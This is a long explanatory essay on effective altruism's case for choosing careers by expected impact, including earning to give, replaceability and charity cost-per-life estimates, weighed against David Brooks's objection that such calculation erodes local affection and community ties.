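# High-impact careers or direct service: effective altruism's case and the objection from local relationships

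## What the dispute is about and how it began

Effective altruism is a project and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and then acts on the answer. Its supporters apply the idea to jobs as well as donations. They hold that people who want to help should choose a career by how much good they can expect it to do, even if the work keeps them far from anyone who benefits, and should not assume that volunteering or a charity job does more. Critics reply that planning a life this way cuts the giver off from particular people and places. A 2013 newspaper profile of Jason Trigg, a young programmer, brought the argument to a wide audience.

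Dylan Matthews profiled Trigg in the Washington Post on May 31, 2013. Trigg was 25, had a computer science degree from MIT, and wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, which uses computers to trade very fast. He had taken the job so that he could give away about half his pay. He gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets. He lived with three roommates, walked to work, and told Matthews he wouldn't know how to spend a large amount of money.

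Trigg compared what he could achieve in different careers. He might have gone into academic research, or joined the Peace Corps, the US government programme that sends volunteers to live and work in poorer countries. But a quantitative analyst at a firm like his could earn well over $100,000 a year, and Matthews put the cost of saving one life through the foundation at about $2,500. At that price, donating half of a $100,000 salary would save twenty lives a year. Trigg thought this was better than anything he could manage on an academic's salary, or than going to live somewhere without running water. Taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income is called earning to give.

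### What it costs to save a life

The cost of saving a life has gone up since. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities to advise donors, publishes the figures most people in this debate use. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* now lists the Against Malaria Foundation at $5,500 per life saved, averaged over the money GiveWell directed there from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell's other three top charities are somewhat cheaper: $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate infants, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements. At $5,500 per life, Trigg's $50,000 would save about nine people a year rather than the twenty he had counted on.

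A net costs about $6, but preventing one death with nets costs thousands of dollars. GiveWell (2017), quoting the philosopher Peter Singer at length, explains that most children who receive a net would have survived without one, and some nets go unused. One charity used to tell donors that a $10 net saves a life, so $100 saves ten. Dividing GiveWell's cost per death prevented by its cost per net gives roughly nine hundred nets for each death prevented.

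GiveWell calls its own estimates "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally, since they depend on guesses about how well a programme will work outside the studies that tested it, and on judgments about how to weigh a death against a rise in income. The estimates also vary by location. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria kills an unusually high share of young children. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the expected number of deaths averted at 67,000, which works out at roughly $4,100 each.

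The value of a donation like Trigg's depends on what the next dollar buys, and that falls as a charity raises more, because a sensible charity spends its first dollars where they go furthest. GiveWell (2021) gives an invented example in which $1 million of nets in the worst-hit areas saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million, spent where malaria is less common, saves 250 at $8,000 each. Anyone who gives after the first million therefore pays $8,000 per life saved. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced in November 2026 that it would put another $3.5 billion behind GiveWell's recommendations, for a total of $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that more money lowers the value of each further dollar,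 though he still expects GiveWell to find far more good programmes than it can pay for. A programmer starting out today should therefore probably expect to save fewer people per dollar than Trigg did. The donations would still save several lives a year, and the critics' main complaints would apply at either cost per life.

### From a drowning child to career advice

When Matthews asked Trigg where he had got the idea, Trigg said, "I feel like I'd read stuff by Peter Singer." Others like Trigg told Matthews much the same.

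Singer, an Australian philosopher, published the essay in 1972, and Giving What We Can reproduces it as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. It begins with East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned nine million people into refugees. Singer's principle is that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Under his weaker version, they ought to prevent only what is very bad, and only when they would give up nothing morally significant. In his example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

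Almost everyone agrees that the child in the pond should be rescued. The dispute arises because the principle takes "no account of proximity or distance", so a Bengali ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child ten yards away. The principle also ignores how many other people could help but don't, so a passer-by should still pull the child out even if others are standing round the pond doing nothing.

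Singer did allow one reason for starting close to home, which is that people may be better judges of what a neighbour needs and better placed to provide it. He thought this might once have justified caring more about the poor of one's own town than about famine victims in India, but that modern transport, communications and expert relief workers had almost entirely removed the advantage. That is a claim about how aid works in practice, so critics who believe in local knowledge can argue that it is false for some kinds of help without disputing his moral principle.

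Singer's essay is mostly about money. It touches on work when he considers the objection that, under some utilitarian theories, everyone ought to work full time to increase the balance of happiness over misery. But advice about which job to take came from Oxford almost forty years later.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can with his colleague William MacAskill. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. It had 64 members after a year and has since counted more than 11,000. Ord promised to give away £1 million over his life, a great deal for an academic earning about $50,000 a year. MacAskill then reasoned that the poor are helped by the amount of money that reaches them, and that a banker who gave generously could send far more than a philosopher who gave nearly everything. In late 2011 he gave a talk at Oxford titled "Want an ethical career ..."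 With his former student Benjamin Todd, he started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life.

The movement still had no name, though some members had been using "super-hardcore do-gooder" as a stopgap. They needed a name for the body that would house both organisations, and seventeen people chose one by vote on 3 December 2011, according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). That body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, has since described effective altruism as an intellectual project of working out how to benefit others as much as possible and a practical project of acting on the findings, according to *Definition of effective altruism*, an entry on the movement's own forum.

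In 2013, acting on the findings mostly meant fighting global poverty and disease. The movement later took on the far future and threats to humanity's survival. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, treats this change as a move from faraway places to faraway times. The dispute over Trigg belongs to the earlier period, which makes it easier to follow, because everyone in it accepts that a child with malaria is a real person in trouble.

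### The two positions

Direct service means helping people in person, whether as a volunteer at a soup kitchen or as a paid nurse. A high-impact career is one that a person chooses because it seems likely to do more good than their other options. A job can be both, as it might be for the only surgeon in a district. Earning to give is the kind of high-impact career that attracted the most press attention. Mounk calls finance and other lucrative work the "trademark recommendation" of 80,000 Hours, but adds in a note that when he wrote to the organisation himself, Todd sent him thoughtful, less simple advice. 80,000 Hours maintains that earning to give is the best path for only a fraction of people.

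The moral disagreement is between impartiality and partiality. Impartiality means counting equal benefits to different people equally, whatever their distance from the giver or relation to the giver. Partiality means giving extra weight to one's own family, friends, neighbours or community. Much ordinary charity is partial. Mounk points out that many people donate because they feel tied to a place or grateful to their old university, and that they may stop giving if told to send the money where it does more good.

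The effective altruists' case begins with impartiality. If every life counts the same, and a year's work or a thousand dollars does far more good in some uses than in others, then someone who wants to help has reason to look for the better uses and no reason to look only in their own town. Supporters apply the same test to careers, since a career is the largest resource most people have. They compare careers by expected impact, which is the good an option would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. They subtract whatever would have happened anyway, since someone else would often have done the job. They don't automatically favor either the helping professions or finance. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and a member of 80,000 Hours, told Matthews that he had gone into medicine on the naive thought that medics do good, and wasn't sure he would do it again. Ord and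 MacAskill also recommend policy work, advocacy and research, and MacAskill thought he should stay out of banking himself because he could do more by influencing other people.

The critics think much of the worth of helping lies in the relationship between the people involved. Someone who drives the same old man to the hospital every week also keeps him company, gets to know him, and may one day need a lift in return. A bank transfer to a malaria charity does none of this. The critics fear that people who arrange their whole lives around results in places they will never see will grow less fond of those nearby and less able to rely on them. Some critics would have giving start with local people and institutions. Others care more that help should run in both directions, among members of a community with no fixed division into donors and recipients. All of them can accept that bed nets save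 children, and how many, and still hold that this doesn't settle how a person ought to live.

### Three questions in one

Both sides tend to argue at once about where help should go, what work to do, and what kind of person to become. Answering one of these questions settles much less about the others than either side tends to assume.

The dispute between impartiality and partiality is about where help should go, and it comes up for anybody with twenty dollars to spare. Matt Wage, another finance worker in Matthews's article, gave an example of the sort effective altruists like. Providing and training a guide dog for one blind American costs about $40,000. The same money, he said, could cure between 400 and 2,000 people in developing countries of blindness. The price he quoted, $20 a person, fits only the top of that range; the bottom implies $100. If he is right, a retired teacher can act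 on the comparison as well as a trader can, without either changing jobs.

The choice of work is separate from the choice of whom to help. A nurse who leaves Boston for a clinic in Congo has chosen direct service to strangers. A small-town lawyer who gives half her fees to the local hospice is earning to give, but she favors her own community. So even if distant lives count equally, the case for working on Wall Street needs many further premises about pay, talent and what charities do with money. Likewise, showing that Wall Street damages people's character wouldn't show that their donations should stay local.

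The remaining issue is character, which is harder to settle because it depends partly on how people respond to the lives they choose. Matthews also wrote about Jeff Kaufman, a developer at Google, and his wife, Julia Wise, who were giving away at least 45 percent of their income. By their own account, they lived on $10,000 in 2012. They kept costs down partly by moving in with Kaufman's family, so they were giving money to strangers while sharing a house with relatives and relying on them for it. One couple can't show what usually happens, but their case shows that people can give to distant strangers without living detached from those close to them.

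The profile soon drew replies. Reihan Salam, in the National Review, saw in Trigg's plan a conservative preference for private action over politics. 80,000 Hours rejected that reading, saying that almost everyone it knew who was earning to give would welcome effective government aid just as gladly. The reply that matters most here is David Brooks's New York Times column, *The Way to Produce a Person*, which appeared on June 4, four days after the profile. A day later, *The Way to Produce an Engineer* (2013), a blog post, applied the column to another profession. Brooks worried that a job taken only for the money would wear away the commitment behind it, that Trigg was making himself a means rather than an end, and that reasoning about distant people would crowd out affection for close ones. 80,000 Hours answered the week after the profile. It agreed that the first worry was real, though Brooks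 had offered no evidence that it outweighed the good Trigg was doing, and it rejected the other two.

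## The case for choosing a career by its expected impact

In 2013 MacAskill made the case for careers like Trigg's in a short article for general readers. Finance pays far more than charity work, and a charity that loses one good applicant can usually hire another. Charities also differ greatly in how much they achieve per dollar, so a donor, who can choose among all of them, has an advantage over an employee, who works for one. MacAskill concluded that many people who want to help would do more good by earning as much as they can and giving a good part of it away.

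### What the pay gap buys

By his figures, a banker starts on about $80,000 a year, can rise past $500,000, and earns $10 million over a career. A charity worker starts on about $40,000, rarely makes more than $100,000 even as an executive director, and earns $2.5 million over a career. A banker who gives away half would donate $5 million, enough to pay two charity workers for their whole careers, and would keep twice what a charity worker earns.

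MacAskill called career earnings of $10 million typical for a banker, but that means averaging $250,000 a year for forty years, and not everyone who starts in banking stays that long. A banker who earned $5 million and gave away half would pay for one charity worker, which only equals doing the charity work directly. Below that, the case for banking has to rest on something other than the pay gap.

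MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses an example with a smaller gap. A graduate he calls Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job with expected earnings of $150,000, give away two thirds, and live on the same $50,000. Her donations would then pay for two doctors where there would have been one. The $150,000 is an average over all possible outcomes, including the small chance of an enormous income, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the gap between median earnings may well be less than threefold. So most people in Sophie's position might give less than the average implies, while a few give many times more. That needn't matter to someone who only wants the total to be large, but it's harder on a person who took a job she disliked and didn't become one of those few.

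### Whether someone else would have done the work

Effective altruists use the term replaceability for the idea that a person's impact in a job depends on what the next candidate would have done. MacAskill gives the example of a passer-by trained in CPR who is keeping a woman alive after a heart attack until the ambulance comes. A second person who knows CPR would be no hero for pushing the first one aside and taking over. He thinks charity jobs are often like this, because so many people compete for them. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a doctor and the next candidate would save nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job. Banks have plenty of applicants too, but the next candidate for a bank job probably wouldn't donate much, since the average American household gives away less than 5 percent of its income. So Sophie can count nearly all of her donations as a difference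 she has made.

Hiring is rarely as simple as the CPR case, where another rescuer is already at work and the patient needs only one. A charity with a vacancy may find nobody suitable, or may have work for both applicants. The rejected candidate also goes on to do something else. In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the method of comparing a worker only with her replacement the "Simple Analysis". He criticised it for ignoring the chain of further replacements that can follow when the rejected candidate takes another job.

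How much good someone does by taking a job can depend greatly on what the displaced candidates do next. Suppose Sophie and Amir compete for a charity post in which she would save ten lives a week and he would save nine. Sophie gets the job, so Amir goes to another charity and saves eight lives a week there, beating Clara, who would have saved seven. If Clara gives up and sells insurance, Sophie's decision saves two more lives a week, because she saves one more than Amir would have in her post and he saves one more than Clara would have in his. But if Clara finds a post that would otherwise have stayed empty and saves six lives a week there, Sophie's decision saves eight more.

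The answer is closer to one or to eight depending on whether the field is short of good people, which varies by job market and over time. MacAskill notes that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than his account, but sets this aside because it doesn't affect the philosophical point. That's fair in a philosophy paper, but a graduate needs the number to choose between two job offers.

### Guide dogs and trachoma

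To show how much charities differ in effectiveness, MacAskill used the same guide-dog comparison as Matt Wage. He wrote that curing one person of trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, costs less than $25, and that a donor could cure 1,000 people for the $40,000 price of one guide dog. His estimate is conservative, since $40,000 would pay for 1,600 cures at $25 each.

He needed more than that, because the operation doesn't cure blindness. Years of repeated infection scar the inside of the eyelid until it turns inward and the lashes scrape the eye, which is very painful and can permanently cloud the cornea. Surgeons operate at this stage to prevent blindness, as GiveWell's *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) had explained four years before MacAskill's article. GiveWell took a price of $20 to $60 per operation and assumed that the condition comes back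 in half of patients. It looked for the share of people with inturned lashes who would go blind without surgery, but couldn't find it. If half would, preventing one case of blindness costs $80 to $240. If only one in twenty would, GiveWell put the cost at well over $1,000; the same calculation gives $800 to $2,400.

The mistake still spread widely. Singer said in a 2013 TED talk that curing a blind person would cost $20 to $50. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a post on the effective altruists' forum, criticised him for the claim. Singer replied below the post that he had misspoken and should have said "preventing". His source was Toby Ord, who had started from $7.14 per eye and a 77 percent success rate. An infectious disease doctor, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, defended a figure of about $100 per case of blindness prevented. Singer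 thought his point would be just as strong if a guide dog cost as much as saving the sight of 400 people, or even 40.

By then GiveWell was looking at cataracts, which surgeons can reverse. GiveWell's *Update on our views on cataract surgery* estimated very roughly $1,000 for each severe loss of sight reversed, but GiveWell had no charity to recommend and put the project on hold in 2018. Jeff Kaufman reports in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023) that effective altruists have mostly stopped comparing guide dogs with blindness prevention, partly because they couldn't tell people they persuaded where to donate. He calculated what it would cost to save a child's sight with vitamin A supplements, which GiveWell does recommend, if that were the supplements' only purpose. About one child in 1,100 who gets the pills would otherwise go blind, so at $2.70 a child, preventing one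 case of blindness would cost around $3,000.

| Estimate | Cost per person | People helped for $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill in 2013, trachoma "cure" | under $25 | 1,600 (he said 1,000) |
| GiveWell in 2009, half would go blind | $80–240 | 170–500 |
| GiveWell in 2009, one in twenty would go blind | $800–2,400 | 17–50 |
| Doctor's estimate in 2017, trachoma | about $100 | 400 |
| GiveWell in 2017, cataract surgery | about $1,000 | 40 |
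| Kaufman in 2023, vitamin A | about $3,000 | 13 |

Singer is right that the conclusion survives. Preserving the sight of even thirteen people outweighs providing one guide dog, however much the dog's owner gains. But the ratio that made the example famous was off by a factor of between three and a hundred. The people who repeated it could have found a correction on the website of the charity evaluator they most admired.

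Donors who want to pay for these operations also have fewer patients left to reach. The International Coalition for Trachoma Control's *Key statistics* reports 1.2 million people with inturned lashes in March 2026, down from 7.6 million in 2002. WHO's *Trachoma* (2026) reports that surgeons and health workers treated almost 99,000 people with the condition in 2025.

### How much charities really differ

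MacAskill's paper relies on the Disease Control Priorities project's estimates of how many years of healthy life health programmes in poor countries gain per dollar. He reports that, by these estimates, the best programmes do sixty times as much good as the median one. If so, Sophie would save more lives by donating to the best programmes than by working for a middling charity, even if she could give only half the salary the charity would have paid her.

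Todd went back to this claim a decade later. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) collects every dataset he could find on health, schooling, climate and American social policy. In nearly all the large ones, most programmes did a little good and a few did an enormous amount. The top 2.5 percent were 20 to 200 times better than the median programme, but only 8 to 20 times better than the mean. Todd thinks the mean is the fairer benchmark because it accounts for the chance that someone who picks a programme blindly will land on one of the very good ones.

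Todd also thinks the measured gaps between programmes are wider than the real ones. If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, their results are very unequal, though every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Likewise, a programme at the top of the list has probably had good luck in its trials as well as real merit, so its next result will tend to be worse. In the 2006 data, for example, bed nets provided 90 healthy years per $1,000, while GiveWell's 2022 figures imply about six. Todd attributes most of the fall to errors in the early estimates and the rest to the best opportunities having gone. He guesses that the top programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, and more likely near the bottom of that range. He allows for a wider spread once research and lobbying are included, since some of philanthropy's biggest successes came from work that nobody could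 have tested in a trial.

The same data bear on whether to give close to home. Todd found figures for about 200 British public health programmes, which dealt with problems such as smoking and road accidents. The best 2.5 percent gained about 15 healthy years per £1,000, less than the average programme in poor countries, at 23 per $1,000. On those numbers, a programme picked at random in a poor country would do more good, on average, than one of the best in Britain. But the corrected figure for bed nets is six, well below the uncorrected British figure of 15, so the raw estimates aren't enough to show where giving does more good. A fair comparison would apply the same scrutiny to the British estimates, and many of them would presumably shrink too.

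### The sum for any job

The pieces of the argument fit into one formula, which works for a charity job, a bank job or anything in between:

**difference made = (own contribution − the replacement's contribution) + what the displaced person does instead + (extra donations × effectiveness of the recipient)**

Comparing careers by expected impact requires measuring the good they do in one unit, such as lives saved. This assumes that the good done by a nurse, a lobbyist and a bed net can be measured on a single scale.

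The subtraction in the first bracket assumes that the employer would have hired somebody else and that the applicant can guess how good that person would have been. If the post would have stayed empty, there is nothing to subtract, and the worker can count her whole contribution. Todd's chain of replacements covers what the displaced person does instead. MacAskill's example of ten lives against nine omits this chain, so it leaves out whatever Amir does after losing the job.

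A worker's extra donations are whatever she gives beyond what her replacement in the job would have given. Earning to give does well on this measure because so few people give away a third or a half of their pay. But donors can be replaceable too. If a large foundation would have filled the charity's budget anyway, the extra dollars mostly free the foundation's money for its next choice, and their worth depends on how good that choice is. Anyone giving to GiveWell's charities may be in this position, because Coefficient Giving has billions of dollars to give.

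MacAskill estimates that a typical graduate would do forty times as much good by earning to give as by working for a charity. Using numbers he calls conservative, he assumes that her donations would fund two workers, that they would work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened without her. Two times ten, divided by a half, is forty.

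Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in them compound. With Todd's lower figure of three in place of ten, the answer falls to twelve. If also only a fifth of her charity work would have happened anyway, it falls to seven and a half, and if she earns enough to fund only one worker rather than two, it falls below four. The last change matters most for the later history of the idea. If the graduate could get a job at one of the best charities herself, she gains nothing by being able to choose where the money goes, so the three becomes a one and donating comes out barely ahead of working there. It falls behind if she would be unusually good at the job.

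MacAskill gives two further reasons for donating to a cause rather than working for it directly, and neither depends on these numbers. Donors can support any cause, while someone who wants to work for one has to find a vacancy. Donors can also switch causes more easily. Someone who has worked in poverty relief for twenty years and then decides that climate change matters more would struggle to move into green technology, but a donor who reached the same conclusion could easily redirect their donations.

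He didn't think everyone should do this. Somebody has to work for the charities, and the argument depends on a world in which a few people hold most of the wealth and keep it. He noted that his conclusion would no longer hold if his readers succeeded in changing that world. He also suggested that an unsure graduate try a well-paid job for a year or two, since moving from there into charity is easier than moving the other way.

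### Harmful jobs

The paper goes further than the article and defends some careers that many people think wrong, such as engineering for an oil company. MacAskill argues that if Sophie refuses the job, someone else will take it and the company will emit as much carbon dioxide as before. If she accepts, she can give her salary away and may even find ways to reduce emissions, so nobody is worse off and the people her donations reach are better off. His real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill rules out careers such as contract killing, and he recognises that a person can betray their deepest commitments by taking a job, as in Bernard Williams's story of George and the chemical weapons factory.

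In the oil example, the replaceability argument assumes that the next engineer would be at least about as productive as Sophie. But her employer presumably picked her because she seemed better at the job. If she is more capable than her rival, she may help the company find and burn more oil, whatever she feels about it. Her getting the job is therefore some reason to think she would produce more carbon dioxide, though MacAskill says there is none.

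### An hour at the soup kitchen

The same reasoning applies to how people use their spare time. In *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rational decision-making, retells an old puzzle from economics about a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could instead have worked an extra hour and used the pay to hire someone to work at the kitchen for five hours.

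If a lawyer takes home $100 an hour and a soup kitchen can hire a server for $20, donating an hour's pay gives the kitchen five hours of work, compared with one if she serves soup herself. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses a more extreme example, in which a corporate lawyer on $1,000 an hour could pay for 100 people to do the work, which implies a wage of $10 and no tax. The first lawyer could also donate to a different charity. If she worked one extra hour a week for fifty weeks, she would earn $5,000 a year, enough to save about nine tenths of a life at GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved through bed nets.

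Yudkowsky's explanation is that money exists so people can specialise, each doing what they do best and paying others for the rest. Nobody who wants beef for dinner considers raising a cow to avoid the pain of spending money. He thinks people who apply a different standard to their good causes don't much care whether the work gets done.

The calculation fails when the lawyer can't be paid for the extra hour. Many lawyers are on a fixed salary and would earn nothing more by working on Saturday. The same is true of teachers, students and retirees. Yudkowsky makes an exception for people who can't get as much paid work as they want, but that exception covers most people's weekends, when the alternative to an hour at the soup kitchen is an hour at home.

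The argument also fails if the donation never happens. If an hour of the lawyer's pay funds five hours of help, working and donating beats volunteering only if she follows through more than one time in five. This may be harder than it sounds, because nobody is waiting for her to bill an extra hour and donate the pay, as people would be if she had agreed to serve lunch at noon. Yudkowsky admits that giving money hurts more than giving time, because people can see their bank balance drop but can't see how many hours they have left to live.

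Yudkowsky is happy for a lawyer to volunteer if the soup kitchen needs legal work, provided she gives it a solid block of time rather than odd minutes scattered over three weeks. An hour of her work may then be worth more to the kitchen than an hour of her pay. If her firm charges $300 an hour and she keeps $100, the kitchen would need three hours of her pay to buy one hour of her work. Readers of the essay raised Wikipedia as another example. One, who handled its press enquiries as a volunteer, said it wanted the knowledge of the very rich even more than their money. Another pointed out that experts can improve an article five minutes at a time, and that paying someone to write about an obscure subject makes little sense.

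Yudkowsky discussed what the lawyer herself might get out of the hour the next day, in *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately*. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings that come from helping someone, and "utilons" are units of expected good. People who give also like to be thought generous. Yudkowsky complains that they look for one charity to provide all three and end up with a mediocre amount of each. He recommends pursuing each separately. People can get the warm feeling from small acts that help someone in person, such as serving at a soup kitchen or holding a door open for an old lady, and choose their main donation by calculation, even if it doesn't move them.

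This is sensible advice for a lawyer who would lose heart without volunteering on Saturdays, and it answers the charge that effective altruists want soup kitchens to close. But in their ranking, helping an old lady through a heavy door matters because it keeps the donor's spirits up, so helping anyone else through it would do as well. Critics who value helping for the relationship it creates won't recognise their view in this, because a relationship with a particular person isn't a feeling that the donor could get more easily elsewhere.

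### What 80,000 Hours took back

In July 2015 MacAskill asked his colleagues at 80,000 Hours what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give for the long term. The four answers, including his own, were 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. He had once thought the share was large, but charities run by effective altruists had since begun to report that they lacked good staff more than money. A few people earning to give could already pay several salaries each, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation planned to spend billions. These changes reduced the value of an extra donation in the formula and increased the value of an extra worker.

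MacAskill also regretted the publicity. 80,000 Hours had led with earning to give when it launched because the idea was simple and controversial, and journalists then wrote about little else. He still thought that far too few people outside the movement considered it. If global poverty is the most important cause and direct cash payments are among the best ways to fight it, he thought, the right share of people earning to give is probably above 10 percent. This exception matters for anyone in Trigg's position. Some effective altruists thought he had overcorrected. *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* suggests, without much confidence, a share closer to 50 percent and possibly as high as 80.

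In the same month, Todd published a correction, 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He still held that a worker achieves less than she appears to, but no longer thought anyone could say how much less without studying the particular job. The employer might not find anybody else at that salary, or the best candidate might be far better than the next, as organisations often told him. The candidate who missed out would also do good elsewhere. Even if half of a large benefit would have happened anyway, the worker's contribution is still large.

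He applied this to harm as well, since half of a great deal of harm is still a great deal. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences also forbid harming someone even when another person is about to do it. It is wrong, for example, to shoot a man just before a hitman does. This removes much of the support for MacAskill's argument about the oil engineer, and 80,000 Hours now advises against taking a job one thinks harmful in order to donate. Its page on earning to give used to feature Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving his fortune away. After FTX collapsed and billions of dollars of customers' money went missing, the organisation wrote that it felt ashamed of having promoted him.

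Todd ended the 2015 correction with an apology. He worried that the simple version of the argument had put people off jobs at good organisations, including MacAskill's own, 80,000 Hours. MacAskill's paper, which first appeared online two years earlier, had closed by lamenting that thousands of brilliant graduates go into "ethical" careers each year and so let people die.

Todd still supported earning to give, but he now called replaceability a fairly weak argument for it. He put more weight on the fact that some people are much better at making money than at anything else a charity needs, and on donors' freedom to move their donations as the evidence changes.

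### The advice today

In its current guidance, 80,000 Hours suggests earning to give to people who are well suited to a lucrative job and have no equally good opening elsewhere, or who already have such a job and like it. It suggests that anyone torn between earning to give and working for a charity ask the charity which it would prefer. A graduate who could donate $30,000 a year, for example, would ask whether the charity would rather have the money or the graduate. The charity can weigh the replacement, the vacancy and the value of the money from direct knowledge. Charities may be too polite to reply frankly, but even a hesitant reply is better evidence than a guess about Amir.

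The career of Kaufman, the Google developer from Matthews's article, reflects the change. According to 80,000 Hours, he earned $250,000 and donated half of it, at a time when the head of a nonprofit earned $65,000. His donations would have covered nearly two such salaries. He and Julia Wise gave about $2 million over thirteen years, roughly half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends, and Kaufman estimates that this half saved around 200 lives. In 2022 he left Google to work on a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. The couple now give much less and expect to do most of their good through their work.

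His move fits the general direction of the advice. Todd argued in his 2023 review that choosing the right problem matters more than choosing the best programme to address it. He estimates that programmes within a field differ in impact by 3 to 10 times, and thinks whole fields often differ by 100 or 1,000 times. The larger figures come from Todd's own comparisons of problems such as climate change and education, and nobody can check them the way GiveWell checks bed nets. Anyone who accepts them will choose a problem before an employer, and will care less about salary than about being useful on that problem.

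80,000 Hours now focuses on AI. In September 2026, the menu of careers on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* began with nine that concern AI, from technical safety research to policy and advocacy. Earning to give came under "other top paths", along with journalism and preventing pandemics. Global health, the cause that moved Trigg, was still on the list of core problems, below loss of control over AI and extreme concentrations of power.

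Todd's book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out in May 2026 and is less narrowly focused. 80,000 Hours announced it as a general introduction that favours no particular cause and discusses AI where relevant. The publisher promises that Todd will explain why doing good "might involve focusing on AI as much as on climate change", and which jobs machines are likely to take over. The premise that a career is the most important decision most people will make hasn't changed since 2011. But the announcement includes a question about why the book isn't called something like "20,000 Hours", if human-level AI may be only a few years away.

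### Where this leaves the objection

Brooks's first worry was about people who take a job only for the money. Most of the careers 80,000 Hours now recommends don't fit that description. A researcher who studies how to keep AI systems under control, or a civil servant who plans for pandemics, works directly on the problem she cares about and may well take a pay cut to do it. The worry still applies to the minority who earn to give in a job they dislike, but 80,000 Hours tells people who wouldn't find earning to give motivating to do something else.

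The complaint about leaving one's own place and people is as strong as before. A person who chooses a career by its expected impact goes wherever she expects to do the most good, and has no reason to consider her home town except as it affects her happiness or her work. In one way the newer advice puts more distance between her and the people she helps. Trigg could have visited a village where families slept under nets he had paid for. If Kaufman's project catches an outbreak early, he will never know whom it saved, and they will never know they were in danger, though he can still know his neighbours in Boston.

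Replaceability can also count in favour of staying. Hundreds of people might apply for a post at a large charity, but perhaps no one else will drive an old man to the hospital on Thursdays. If his usual driver moves away for a better career, the whole loss counts against her decision under the formula, because there is no replacement's contribution to subtract. If he wanted her company rather than the lift, the loss would count even if another volunteer started driving him the following week. Effective altruists can include all this in the calculation and still conclude that a few dozen lifts weigh little against a child's life. Their critics doubt that such a friendship belongs in the calculation at all.

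## The objection from affection, dependence and local community

Brooks worried that people who get used to calculating in this way may become worse at friendship. In the column, which the Las Vegas Sun reprinted, he wrote that a child in Pakistan or Zambia is as valuable as your own only if you see the world "on a strictly intellectual level". Few people do, because few can feel for a statistic what they feel for a child they have fed and played with. He was wary of "inverting the natural order of affections".

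He warned people who choose a job for some distant good it serves, even though the daily work doesn't excite them. He thought they might come to love humanity in general but not the people around them. The rationality they use to perceive distant things might grow until it eclipsed the affection and "capacity for vulnerability and dependence" they use with people close to them. They might end up looking across humanity "as a detached god".

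### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, Brooks's argument runs like this:

1. People perceive distant strangers mainly by reasoning, and deal with those around them through affection, which includes letting themselves be vulnerable and dependent. (Empirical.)
2. Both faculties grow with use, and as reasoning about the far grows, affection for the near tends to shrink. (Empirical.)
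3. People who take an unexciting job for the sake of a distant good exercise their reasoning about the far a great deal and their affection much less. (Empirical.)
4. Such people therefore risk becoming less able to love and depend on those around them. (Follows from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. That would be a serious loss, whatever their donations achieve. (A value judgment.)
6. So anyone drawn to such a career has reason to be cautious. (Conclusion.)

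Brooks gives little evidence for the empirical premises. His closest support is a remark, in his separate warning about being corrupted by one's job, that the brain is malleable and every activity changes a person slightly. That makes it likely that people get better at what they practise, but it doesn't show that they get worse at something else. Taking up chess, for example, doesn't usually make people love their children less. Long hours at work do take time away from family, but this happens to surgeons and charity directors alike, whatever their reasons for working.

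The premise about how donors spend their days looks weakest. Trigg wrote trading software. Choosing a charity might take him an afternoon a year, and the rest of the time he was reasoning about prices, not about children in Zambia. If abstract thinking at work were enough to wear away affection, Brooks's warning would apply to tax accountants too. The premise fits a researcher at GiveWell better, because she does compare distant lives all day. But Brooks was warning people who don't find their work absorbing, and she probably does, so the warning probably doesn't apply to her either.

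"Inverting" is also too strong a word, because someone who counts lives equally values the child in Zambia as much as the child next door, not more. Brooks could reply that people who care equally about both will still send nearly all their money to Zambia if it does far more good there, and that their attention may shift there too. He may be right about some donors. But he says "might" or "may" at every step, so a few cold-hearted donors would be enough to make his claim true. A reader choosing a career needs to know how common such donors are.

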